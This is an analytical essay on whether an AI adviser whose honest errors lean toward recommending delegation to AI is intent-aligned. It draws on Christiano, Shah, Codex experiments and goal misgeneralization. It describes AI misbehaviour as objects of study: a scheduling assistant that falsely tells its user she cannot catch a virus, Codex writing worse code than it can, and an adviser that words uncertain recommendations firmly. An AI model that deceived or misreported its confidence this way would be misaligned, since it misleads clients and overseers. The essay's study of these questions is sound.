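# Systematic Bias and Honest Error in Intent-Aligned AI Advisers

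## What intent alignment requires of an adviser

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts or advises. Intent alignment concerns the system's motivation, not its competence, which is its knowledge and ability. An AI adviser that sincerely tries to help a client but gets the answer wrong has fallen short in competence but is still intent-aligned.

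That sorting is easy to accept for occasional mistakes but harder to apply when an adviser's mistakes all lean in the same direction. For example, training might leave a language model predictably too ready to recommend delegation (handing a task or decision from people to an AI system). The model could answer every client in good faith, and its clients as a group would still delegate more than they should.

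### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He restated the definition in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, using the more specific name "intent alignment". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adopts Christiano's wording, as a first approximation, for the narrow technical sense of "aligned".

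Christiano models the definition on a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment. The assistant may know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or too little about H to realise that H would mind it. Christiano even allows that an aligned assistant could build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job, but it would not make the assistant more aligned.

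Philosophers distinguish two readings of a phrase like "trying to do what H wants". On the *de dicto* reading (roughly, "about what is said"), the assistant's aim is to do whatever H wants, under that description. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the particular thing the assistant is trying to do must be something H wants. In Christiano's example, the assistant thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what H wants *de dicto*, but not *de re*, because H does not want apples. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he counts this as aligned behaviour. He grants that the *de re* reading would be defensible, but likes it less because it includes many problems that he thought less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

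An adviser that tells a firm to delegate when the firm would do better not to is like Christiano's assistant who mistakenly brings back apples, provided the adviser was trying to find the answer that serves the firm. But Christiano's example covers a single errand, and he does not discuss an assistant who makes the same mistake for many clients.

He says that an aligned A would also try to do what H wants when finding out H's preferences. It would decide whether to ask "apples or oranges?" by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. So before recommending anything, an intent-aligned adviser should sometimes ask a firm how much it cares about, say, keeping a skill in-house. It can make an honest mistake here too, by failing to see that a question is worth the interruption.

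Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", and one unclear word is "trying". He thinks it is a mistake to infer what a system is trying to do from the objective it was trained to meet. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, he argues, but it would be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximise it. By the same reasoning, training that happened to reward enthusiasm for AI does not necessarily produce a system that is trying to promote AI, though the analogy does not rule this out. Christiano finds the phrase "what H wants" even harder to pin down.

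### Motivation and competence

In a reply to Christiano's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used the definition to divide the task of building AI that does what people want into two parts. One is to build a system that is trying to do what they want, and the other is to make it competent enough to succeed. Shah contrasted this with an older division, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then work out how to obtain it.

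Shah preferred to divide the problem into motivation and competence mainly because this puts the urgent difficulty in motivation. A system that is trying to help will still make mistakes, but he thought these were much less likely to cause something like human extinction. The exception, which Christiano had already noted, is a well-meaning system that builds an unaligned successor. Shah also expected failures to be milder than under the older division, where researchers must define the right behaviour and a powerful optimiser can exploit a slight error in the definition to produce a terrible result. A slightly incompetent helper probably causes small problems. He saw a human precedent too, since he could imagine a person who was really trying to help him but not one who knew how to derive the optimal behaviour for his goals. Finally, dividing the problem this way leaves room for a system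 to learn from people as it interacts with them, which the older division handles awkwardly.

Shah also listed drawbacks of separating intent from competence. Researchers had done little work within this division, and it is informal, whereas the older approach could use the mathematics of expected utility. Critics add that behaviour may not reveal whether an error is one of intent or competence. Christiano conceded in the discussion that he should not have used a claim about urgency to argue for a definition. Classifying an error as one of competence does not settle how much harm it does.

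The belief that incompetence leads to small problems matters most for an adviser. It is plausible for a helper whose mistakes are occasional and unrelated, but an adviser with many clients and a consistent bias could make small mistakes that add up.

Seven years later, Shah was the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks that drew the line in a different place. The paper classifies harm as misalignment when an AI system *knowingly* causes it against the developer's intent, and as a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to the harm. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that overloads a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. However, a footnote defines "knowingly" broadly enough to include a model that has learned an "instinctive"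 bias and a model whose training led it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good.

On that account, a biased adviser could count as misaligned without intending to mislead anyone. But the account fits this case awkwardly. Shah and colleagues measure harm against what the developer intended, so a bias the developer wanted would not count as misalignment, even if it harmed clients. Their category of mistakes covers harm that follows directly from a short sequence of outputs, whereas biased advice would do its harm across thousands of separate conversations.

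### Why the sorting matters for delegation

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose influence over their civilisation in small steps, without any coordinated grab for power by AI systems. Jan Kulveit and other researchers, who described it in 2025, argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they needed human participation. That need weakens as AI becomes more competitive than people at labour, decision-making and even companionship. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. Those who resist replacing people are outcompeted by those who do not, and a loss of influence in one area makes the next loss harder to prevent, as when companies use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of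 how people use language models in practice, suggests that the competition will begin with mixed teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams outcompete human-only teams on efficiency, but their output departs from what human-only teams would value, important work will drift away from human values before any autonomous system takes over.

Delegation decisions are the steps in this process, and an AI adviser can influence many of them. If a tilt counts as incompetence, an adviser can be fully intent-aligned and still steer people towards delegation. A developer could then show that its adviser was sincerely trying to serve every client without showing that the clients were delegating the right amount. If a tilt counts against intent, finding and removing it is part of the alignment problem as Christiano defined it. How much even untilted advisers would help is in dispute. In *Individual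 AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) thinks that a personally aligned AI representative for everyone would help only marginally.

Excess delegation would matter less if people could easily reverse it. In the interview with Filan, Christiano gave two reasons to expect that reversing it would be hard. Once AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who want to stop using it have no comparable alternative. They may also be unsure whether things are going well, and by the time they find out, the AI systems may be powerful enough to prevent a reversal. Christiano was describing misaligned systems, but only the second reason depends on misalignment.

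### Two advisers with the same number of errors

Suppose 100 firms each ask whether to delegate a task to AI, and 50 of them should. Adviser A wrongly says yes to 10 firms and wrongly says no to 10. Adviser B wrongly says yes to 20 and never wrongly says no. Both advisers are right 80 times, but A recommends delegation 50 times, which is the correct total, and B recommends it 70 times.

A's errors are scatter: they fall in different directions and tend to cancel. B's show a tilt, a tendency to fall in one predictable direction, whatever the cause. To put numbers on the difference, score each wrong yes as +1, each wrong no as −1 and each right answer as 0, and call a firm's score *e*. The average score is the adviser's bias. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from that bias. For any set of scores,

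mean of *e*² = (mean of *e*)² + variance,

or, in words, mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. For A the wrong answers cancel, so the bias is 0 and the whole error of 0.20 is variance. For B the bias is 20/100, or 0.20, and its square is 0.04. Twenty of B's scores lie 0.8 from the average and eighty lie 0.2 from it, so the variance is (20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04)/100 = 0.16.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
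|---|---|---|
| Wrong yes | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong no | 10 | 0 |
| Recommendations to delegate | 50 | 70 |
| Bias (average score) | 0 | +0.20 |
| Bias squared | 0 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Four fifths of B's error counts as variance, even though all its mistakes point the same way. This happens because the bias is squared, and the variance share grows as an adviser improves. With only 5 errors in 100, all of them a wrong yes, bias squared would be 0.0025 out of a total of 0.05, or a twentieth. A small bias term is therefore weak evidence that an adviser has no systematic bias. The unsquared average error is a better guide because it directly gives the number of surplus recommendations, which is 20 per 100 firms for B.

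The scoring also treats a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally bad. If one of these errors would ruin a firm, the firm might reasonably want an adviser biased against making that error.

No single firm can see any of this, since each gets only one answer. A client who knew B's record could make good use of it, because B is right all 30 times it says no but only 50 of the 70 times it says yes. A client without the record can rely only on overall accuracy, which is the same for A and B.

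How many extra delegations result depends on how many firms do as they are told. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person whose AI adviser can only talk. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Applied to the 100 firms, replacing A with B adds 20ε delegations on average: 4 if a fifth of the firms follow the advice, 16 if four fifths do. In Oberman's model ε also changes from round to round:

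next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η measures how strongly a message builds reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades. He gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that they are usually right, stops checking, and a year later could not reconstruct the route alone. His theorems mostly concern an adviser that maximises approval, so they do not describe an honest adviser with a tilt. The equation for reliance needs no such motive, though, and if reliance did grow under B, the same tilt would move more firms each year.

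### Three meanings of "systematic"

Researchers call an AI's errors systematic for different reasons, and only one of those reasons is a tilt.

"Systematic" error sometimes means that a model gives the same wrong answer on every run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to a fixed model, usually at least 30 times. They split the error into bias, which persists in the model's average answer, and variance, which changes from run to run. They call the variance share "error-incoherence", and they equate failures in which bias dominates with systematic misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, the variance share grew as models reasoned or acted for longer.

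Their formula has the same form as the one for the 100 firms, but it averages over reruns of one question rather than over firms. This changes which errors count as bias. If A gives each firm the same answer every time it asks, all 20 of its mistakes are pure bias when measured over reruns, although they cancel across firms. Another adviser might wrongly say yes on 40 per cent of runs to each of the 50 firms that should not delegate, and never err with the other 50. Like B, it would make an average of 20 mistakes per 100 firms, and every one would be a wrong yes. Yet over reruns, its squared error of 0.20 would split into 0.08 of bias squared and 0.12 of variance, so most of it would look like noise.

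*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a later re-measurement, found a further problem with how Hägele and colleagues split error into bias and variance. When each sample is a single chosen answer and the most common answer is correct, the bias term vanishes and the method counts all the error as variance, however rarely the model deviates. The adviser that wrongly says yes on 40 per cent of runs would then score as almost entirely incoherent. The choice of measure also affects how incoherence changes with model size. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models are more incoherent than the smallest on the original measure, but on four alternative measures incoherence falls from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

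"Systematic" can also mean that errors share a direction across different questions. This shared direction separates B from A, and it exists only where the questions have a common scale. Questions about delegation have one, because "delegate" and "do not delegate" mean the same thing for every firm. The wrong options in a science quiz usually have nothing in common across questions, so a model can be consistently wrong there without its errors sharing a direction.

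In a third use, the word implies that the errors favour someone. B's tilt would benefit a company that sells AI services, while an equal tilt towards "no" might benefit nobody in particular. But knowing who benefits does not settle how the errors arose. A shop scale that reads heavy earns the shopkeeper money whether the shopkeeper bent the spring or it wore out.

Suppose B's tilt is developer-induced, meaning that the developer's choices of data, reward or instructions produced it, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose also that B is trying to give each of the 100 firms the answer that serves that firm. Is B intent-aligned?

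## The case that tilted advice is an honest mistake

The case for answering yes starts from the point that errors can be predictable without a motive behind them. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high has no motive, yet all its errors fall on one side, and anyone who knows about the fault can predict them. Similarly, the fact that B says yes to too many firms does not show that B is trying to bring about more delegation.

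A thermometer shows that a tilt can exist without a motive, but not that a tilted adviser can be intent-aligned, because a thermometer is not trying to help anyone. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano remarks that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of ability, as with an assistant that cannot recognise or communicate with the person it serves. For B to be intent-aligned despite its tilt, it must be trying to help.

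### How an honest learner acquires a tilt

Suppose half of all delegations to AI succeed, and firms publish accounts of 80 per cent of their successes but only 20 per cent of their failures. Four out of five published accounts then describe a success. A model that learned from those accounts might put the success rate at 80 per cent and recommend delegation to firms that should not delegate. Such a model lacks the competence to correct for the unreported failures, but it could still be looking for the answer that serves each firm best.

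Many biases work without any belief that their owner would admit to. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of human vision, which treats light as coming from above. This is usually right, but it makes people see bumps and hollows in a flat picture with the right shading. People don't discover the assumption by introspection, and it took vision science to reveal it. Johnson also imagines three evaluators who reject a woman's application to study mathematics. One has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. Another sincerely holds egalitarian principles but finds that the applicant "just seems" less suitable. The third is a program that learned from the records of past students, and most of the successful ones were men. The program is the most like B. The egalitarian evaluator is a more awkward comparison for the honest-mistake view, because few people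 would think that her sincerity settles whether she treated the applicant properly.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. In *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer objects that this definition includes mere incompetence. He imagines a basketball referee who gets one rule wrong. When a defender moves sideways into an attacker's path, the foul is the defender's, but this referee always penalises the attacker. The referee's mistakes are systematic, but he makes them equally often against both teams, and the reviewer thinks it obvious that he favours nobody. The reviewer also denies that people are biased when they fit their beliefs to misleading evidence, as people did when they believed the sun went round the earth.

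Comparing B to the referee makes B look better than it should. The referee's mistake always helps the defence, and it evens out only because the teams take turns defending, whereas every mistake B makes benefits companies that sell AI. Even so, the referee would have misunderstood the rule in the same way if one team had defended all game.

### Shah's test of foresight

Later in the comments on Christiano's post, a critic posed a hard case to Shah. Researchers build a perfect imitation of a person who really wants to help and give it a superintelligent question-answering system, or oracle. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the oracle's work on it destroys the world. Shah thought this was clearly a failure of competence. The imitation presumably did not predict the disaster, and it would presumably say it did not want the world destroyed.

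Those two reasons can be used as a test, and B passes it. B expects the firm to gain whenever it recommends delegation, and if asked whether it wanted firms to delegate when they would do better not to, it would say no. The test doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so if destroying the world can be an honest mistake, 20 surplus delegations per 100 firms can be one too.

The critic still objected that once the oracle starts work on the unsafe question, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what its principal wants. Shah replied that he had been judging only the imitation. He said that the combined system had no single motivation, and that if pressed he would say it failed on motivation. The same difficulty arises for an adviser that combines several models. The model that writes the recommendation might pass the test even if the model that gathers the evidence is trying to promote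 AI.

Shah's test also relies, in its second half, on what the agent would say it wanted, and a dishonest adviser would give the same answer as an honest one. With human advisers, researchers can look at what they do with their own money, which is harder to fake.

### Financial advisers who took their own advice

Many financial advisers earn commissions on the funds they sell, and critics often blame this conflict of interest for costly advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) tests a different explanation, that advisers believe in what they recommend. It uses trading records from two Canadian firms, covering more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients from 1999 to 2013. For 3,276 of the advisers, the records include a personal portfolio, which clients could see only if the adviser chose to show it. The advisers could recommend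 any mutual fund. Canadian law required them to deal with clients honestly and in good faith, but did not require them to put clients' interests first.

The advisers invested in much the same way as their clients. Both groups bought funds that had recently done well, and both put almost all their money into active funds, whose managers pick investments, rather than cheaper passive funds, which track an index.

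| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of funds bought, by past-year return | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| Share of assets in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Annual turnover, outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Average annual fund charge | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Annual return against benchmarks, after all fees and rebates | −3.22% | −3.01% |

The last row compares each group's returns with what passive portfolios of similar risk would have earned. A shortfall of 3 per cent costs a client with an average account of C$55,300 roughly C$1,700 a year, and most of it comes from fund charges. Linnainmaa and colleagues also ranked advisers by the returns on their own portfolios, and found that clients of the worst tenth earned about 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the best tenth.

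To check whether clients had simply picked advisers who shared their tastes, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or left the industry. Before the change, only 1 per cent of a client's purchases coincided with a purchase of the same fund by the future adviser. After it, the overlap rose more than fourfold.

Several findings count against another possibility, that advisers bought poor funds for show, to persuade clients to do the same. More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the study, and those who kept their portfolios went on chasing returns and buying expensive active funds when they had no clients left to persuade. Advisers with larger portfolios, relative to the money they advised on, had more to lose from a pretence, yet their investing resembled their clients' more closely. The funds that advisers bought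 only for themselves were even worse, and the average adviser would have earned 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying the clients' portfolios. Clients who became advisers barely changed how they invested.

Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely hold mistaken beliefs, but they do not rule out conflicts of interest for the rest. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. For the sincere majority, a ban on commissions would change little, because these advisers already treat a client's savings as they treat their own. Better education or screening might help, as one would expect with a failure of competence, because these advisers need better beliefs rather than more concern for the client.

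This is the closest human parallel to B. It shows that sincere advisers can make costly errors in one direction across a large market, but it does not show that any language model is sincere. A model has no savings to invest, so researchers cannot repeat the personal portfolio test. It also had no life before training in which they could look for the same habits.

### Sincere beliefs that suit the seller

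A firm can be at fault for bad advice even when its advisers are sincere. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm facing poor incentives could hire exactly those people who will give "sincere, but expensive, advice". They doubt that this happened in their sample, because the advisers were franchisees who drew no salary and the firms checked little beyond their licences. Advisers needed enough clients to stay in business, and those who bought costly, poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers. People may also choose the profession partly because they already believe in active funds.

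An AI developer has much more control over what its adviser believes than those firms had. It can choose the data, train several versions and release the one it prefers. Suppose it trains ten advisers, all sincerely trying to help, whose tilts vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 5 surplus recommendations per 100 firms. The developer releases the one whose clients buy the most AI services. If the tilts are normally distributed and sales rise with tilt, the released adviser will on average have a tilt of about +7.7, or 1.54 standard deviations above zero. None of the advisers intended to sell anything, and the developer may not have intended a tilt either if it was watching only the sales figures.

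The released adviser is still intent-aligned on Christiano's definition, because the definition concerns the assistant's motives and not the motives of whoever chose it. A defender of this view can say that any blame belongs to the developer. That reply is consistent, but it makes intent alignment less reassuring to a client. A company that wanted to oversell AI would not need an adviser that shared its aim. It could find or train a sincere adviser with convenient beliefs, and that adviser would pass any honest test of its motives.

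### Trying to find out what the client wants

Christiano also requires an aligned AI to try to find out what its principal wants. If B keeps advising firms to delegate but never asks what they want to leave to humans, it might seem to fail this requirement.

Whether it does depends on why B is silent. Suppose a wrong recommendation would cost a firm €50,000, and asking a question that would settle the matter would take €2,000 of a manager's time. If B is 90 per cent confident that the firm should delegate, going ahead without asking has an expected cost of 0.1 × €50,000 = €5,000, so B should ask. If over-optimistic training raises B's confidence to 97 per cent, the expected cost falls to €1,500, and B should not ask. B is trying to serve the firm's interests as carefully as it can in both cases, but the tilt has stopped it from asking the question that might have exposed the tilt.

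Asking clients what they want may not help when the adviser is mistaken about funds, as the Canadian advisers were. They had to ask, and at the start of each relationship they recorded the client's risk tolerance, financial knowledge, salary and net worth. These and other client characteristics explained only 0.9 per cent of the variation in how much clients used active funds. When Linnainmaa and colleagues also took account of who the adviser was, the figure rose to 18 per cent. An adviser who thinks active funds are better for everyone has little reason to vary the advice, whatever the client's answers.

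Christiano allows for both kinds of mistake. He writes that an aligned AI would try to work out which thing is right, and "like a human it may or may not ...". He does not excuse a failure to try. An adviser that never considered whether to ask, or that avoided a question because it might lead to a no, would fall short in motivation even if its advice turned out well.

### When the adviser learns of its tilt

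Suppose someone now shows B that 20 of its 70 recommendations to delegate were wrong and all 30 of its recommendations against delegating were right. B then knows that about two in seven of its future recommendations to delegate will be wrong, though not which ones, so it can no longer say that it does not foresee the harm. If it carries on as before, it no longer has the excuse that Shah's test gave it.

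The owner of the faulty thermometer subtracts two degrees, and it seems B should do something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. If she is rational, she will feel some pressure to lower her confidence, recheck her work or ask for another opinion. If she ignored the remark and started treatment, she would not seem to be trying her hardest for the patient.

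The best reply on B's behalf is that allowing for one's own bias is itself a skill, which an adviser can lack while meaning well. Even the theory is unsettled. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, a paper by the philosopher Roger White, explores how hard it is to say whether people should treat their own beliefs as instrument readings, as an outsider would. One difficulty appears when self-doubt is written as a probability. Let *q* be the claim that a firm should delegate and *x* be B's confidence in it. If B thinks its confidence is too high, then

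P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) < *x*.

In words, given that B's confidence is *x*, the claim deserves a confidence lower than *x*. But if B's beliefs obey the laws of probability and B is certain of its own confidence, then it learns nothing new from P(*q*) = *x*, and the left-hand side must equal *x*. So an ideally consistent adviser could never have the doubt that the evidence seems to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as hard to accept, because the tired doctor would be irrational not to doubt herself.

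It is also unclear how much weight a warning deserves. The encyclopedia gives the example of a witness who saw a murder at close range and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. She should probably doubt her identification somewhat, but it is not clear that a finding about witnesses in general should override what she saw. B would be in the same position if its only evidence of bias were that language models as a group lean towards AI.

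B's own record is more specific but still hard to act on. B could try to remove its surplus of 20 recommendations by changing 20 of its 70 yeses to no. If it picked them at random, about 14 of the 20 would have been right. B would then wrongly say no to about 14 firms and still wrongly say yes to about 14. The tilt would be gone, but the number of mistakes would have risen from 20 to about 29. To do better, B would have to tell its good yeses from its bad ones, which it has so far failed to do.

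A more modest correction is for B to match its confidence to its reliability by attaching a probability of 50/70, or 71 per cent, to every yes. Its confidence would then be accurate, but its advice might not change. If B cannot tell which yeses are more likely to be wrong, delegation is still the better bet for each of the 70 firms unless a wrong yes is more than two and a half times as bad as a wrong no. An adviser devoted to each client in turn could therefore know that its advice is tilted and still not change it.

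People are inconsistent at this kind of correction too. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes the psychologists Wilson and Brekke's 1994 survey of experiments in which people were warned about a biasing influence. In some experiments the warning eliminated the bias. In others people adjusted too little, which doesn't suggest that they wanted to be wrong.

Lack of skill is a better excuse for correcting a bias poorly than for not correcting it at all. B may not know which of its yeses are wrong, but it needs little skill to tell a firm that two in seven are, or to suggest a second opinion. A client who wanted good advice would want to know that error rate. If B can state its record when asked but leaves it out of every recommendation, its defender has to argue that B fails to connect the record with the firm it is advising. People do fail in this way, and they readily notice in others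 a bias that they miss in themselves. The excuse is only as plausible for B as the claim that B could not have made the connection.

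## The case that a tilt the model could correct shows a motive

That excuse fails if B could easily have made the connection. Suppose a waiter's bills are often wrong, always in the restaurant's favour, but he gets the sums right whenever a customer asks him to check. Lack of skill doesn't explain the overcharging. Some researchers define misalignment in AI similarly. If a model could have given the answer its user wanted but gave a different one, they attribute the failure to its motivation rather than its competence.

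### The Codex definition

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI language models that write computer programs. They informally call a system misaligned if people want it to do a task that it is "capable" of but "chooses" not to do. They call a system that lacks the ability "just incompetent".

Their appendix on alignment starts from Christiano's definition, which they find hard to apply because it is unclear whether a language model has intentions at all. Codex learned by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of public code. They think it is therefore better described as "trying" to continue whatever is in front of it than as "trying" to help the user. To make this measurable, they replace intention with ability. On their account a model is intent-misaligned if it gives one output where the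 user would prefer another, and it is capable both of

1. giving the preferred output, and
2. telling situations where the user wants that output from situations where the user wants the one it gave.

"Capable" includes abilities that the model does not normally show but that researchers can bring out with a better prompt, a direct edit to the model's internals, or fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than the original training used. Researchers can also infer an ability from the model's success at another task that requires it. The second condition excludes a model that could produce either output but cannot distinguish which one the user wants.

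Chen and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions, so a model that does not meet them may still be misaligned. They note in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

### An experiment with buggy code

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, of which the largest Codex model solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt. For 30 of the problems they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave the models 158 problems under three conditions, with each problem preceded by three correct worked examples, three buggy ones, or none. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

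The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples, the models did significantly worse than with correct ones.

The results after correct examples show that the models could write better code, which meets the first condition. For the second, Chen and colleagues assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach a model to recognise the instruction, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also considered whether strange prompts had confused the models, which would be a failure of ability. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of similar bugs. The effect of model size gives their view some support. One might expect larger models to cope better if the bugs merely confused them, whereas larger models should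 be better at continuing in the style of the preceding code.

Shah welcomed the experiment in an online discussion, where another participant objected that Codex was doing exactly what its training had taught it. Shah answered that he cared whether it solved his problem, not what it was trained for. He meant only that Codex was not motivated to help, not that it was motivated to do something else. A similar result for an adviser would therefore show that it was not fully trying to help its clients, but not that it was trying to promote AI.

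### Applying the conditions to adviser B

To apply the Codex definition to B, researchers would have to know what each of the 20 firms that B wrongly told to delegate would have preferred. They would need a record of outcomes and some knowledge of what each firm values.

Next they would have to show that B could have given the right answer. B already says no 30 times, but it also has to say no to the right firms. Suppose they add a line to the prompt asking B to consider the case against delegation before it answers. If the wrong yeses fall from 20 to 6 and the wrong noes rise from 0 to 2, B has picked out most of its own mistakes, so it was capable of better advice. But the extra line might only make B more cautious. If B removed 14 wrong yeses by changing yeses to noes at random, it would also create about 35 wrong noes, and that result would not show that B could have given better advice.

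The difficulty of meeting the second condition depends on how researchers describe the two outputs. If the outputs are "yes" and "no", B must be able to tell which firms would do better to refuse, which is almost the same as the first condition. If they are "balanced advice" and "a sales pitch", B only has to distinguish a client who wants advice from one who wants a brochure, which is much easier.

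In *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (2021), Beth Barnes, one of the Codex researchers, invited others to run more tests of this kind. One commenter pointed out that a user who prefers working code may also want it to be short, clear and elegant, so a failure on one count does not show that the model could have written code the user would like better overall. Similarly, a prompt that removed B's tilt might also make its advice so slow or vague that firms would prefer the original.

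Barnes also suggested looking for knowledge that a model has but does not use. If the probabilities a model assigns to lines of code reliably indicate which lines contain bugs, she would conclude that the model often "knows" about the bugs. Researchers could look for the same thing in B. Suppose its internal confidence averages 95 per cent for the 50 correct yeses and 60 per cent for the 20 wrong ones, but it words all 70 recommendations equally firmly. Its advice would then leave out information it has that could help these firms.

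### Goals without desires

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adopts the Codex idea of capability and adds a definition of a goal. Under its definitions, a model is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there much faster than they could teach it from scratch. A goal is a capability that needs no tuning, so the model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well.

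The definition draws on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Because the definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or to "desire" it, researchers can apply it to a neural network whose inner workings they do not understand.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a model receives correct feedback in training but pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. The model must still be able to pursue the intended goal there, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a grid world gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point each time a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, so shields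 were worth having. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes, which had experienced a world without monsters, did not make this mistake.

B could have acquired its tilt in the same way. If nearly all the firms in its training cases really should have delegated, "recommend what serves the firm" and "recommend delegation" would have received almost the same feedback, and B could have learned either. To establish this, researchers would need to know that the feedback was correct and that the 100 firms differed from those in training. If the people rating B's answers were too keen on AI, the feedback was wrong, and Shah and colleagues would call the result specification gaming.

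They would also have to show that B's behaviour fits another goal better than the intended one, which is hard. B gives the right answer to 80 of the 100 firms. An adviser devoted to delegation would say yes to all 100, but B says yes to only 70, so its answers fit the goal of serving firms better than the goal of promoting AI. A defender of the motive view could propose a goal in between, such as "recommend delegation unless the case against it is strong", which might fit every answer B gave. Shah and colleagues similarly place the grid-world agent's goal in the middle of a spectrum. But if any intermediate goal is allowed, people can find one to match almost any consistent bias.

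The paper's imaginary scheduling assistant is easier to judge. It learned to arrange social events for a woman called Alice before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she would prefer video calls but still pushes restaurants, and it falsely tells her that she cannot catch the virus if she is vaccinated. Few people would call this an honest mistake. B would be in the same position if it argued for delegation while knowing that a firm would do better not to delegate, but on the honest-mistake view, B expects each firm to gain.

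### What better knowledge would do

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why it matters whether a failure comes from incompetence or from the wrong goal. They describe a planner that uses a learned world model, *p*(next state | current state, action), to forecast where a plan will lead, and a learned reward model, *p*(reward | state), to score it. Improving the world model should make the planner more competent, but if the reward model is systematically biased, this can make matters worse because the planner pursues the wrong goal more skilfully.

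Suppose ten firms would each lose €4,000 by delegating. An adviser with poor forecasts is too pessimistic by €8,000 about five of them and too optimistic by €8,000 about the other five. It predicts a loss of €12,000 for the first five and a gain of €4,000 for the rest, so it wrongly tells five firms to delegate. A second adviser makes the same forecasts, but its reward model adds €10,000 to the score of any plan that uses AI. It scores delegation at −€2,000 for the first five firms and +€14,000 for the rest, so it gives the same advice. If both advisers had perfect forecasts, the first would predict the €4,000 loss for every firm and never recommend delegation, while the second would score every delegation at +€6,000 and recommend all ten.

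| Firms wrongly told to delegate, out of ten | Poor forecasts | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for using AI | 5 | 0 |
| €10,000 bonus for using AI | 5 | 10 |

The biased adviser's poor forecasts had been protecting five of the firms by accident.

Researchers could test B by teaching it the true success rate of delegations. If its tilt comes from reading too many accounts of successful ones, the tilt should shrink. A tilt that stayed the same or grew would suggest that something other than B's forecasts was favouring AI. Researchers would have to check that B was using the new figures, because a model can repeat a statistic without basing its recommendations on it. It is also uncertain how well the planner describes a language model, which has no separate reward model that anyone can inspect. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far networks without such separate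 parts plan towards goals at all.

### An adviser with two aims

B might be trying both to help its clients and to promote AI. Christiano's original definition does not clearly exclude such an adviser, because it *is* trying to do what its principal wants. But when the critic who had raised the example of the careless imitation and the oracle pressed him in the comments about systems with competing aims, Christiano answered that an incoherent system may be trying to do many things. He suggested calling an AI aligned with H "if everything it is trying to do" is what H wants. He added that this was "not great either", and thought the original post was closer to the right level of precision.

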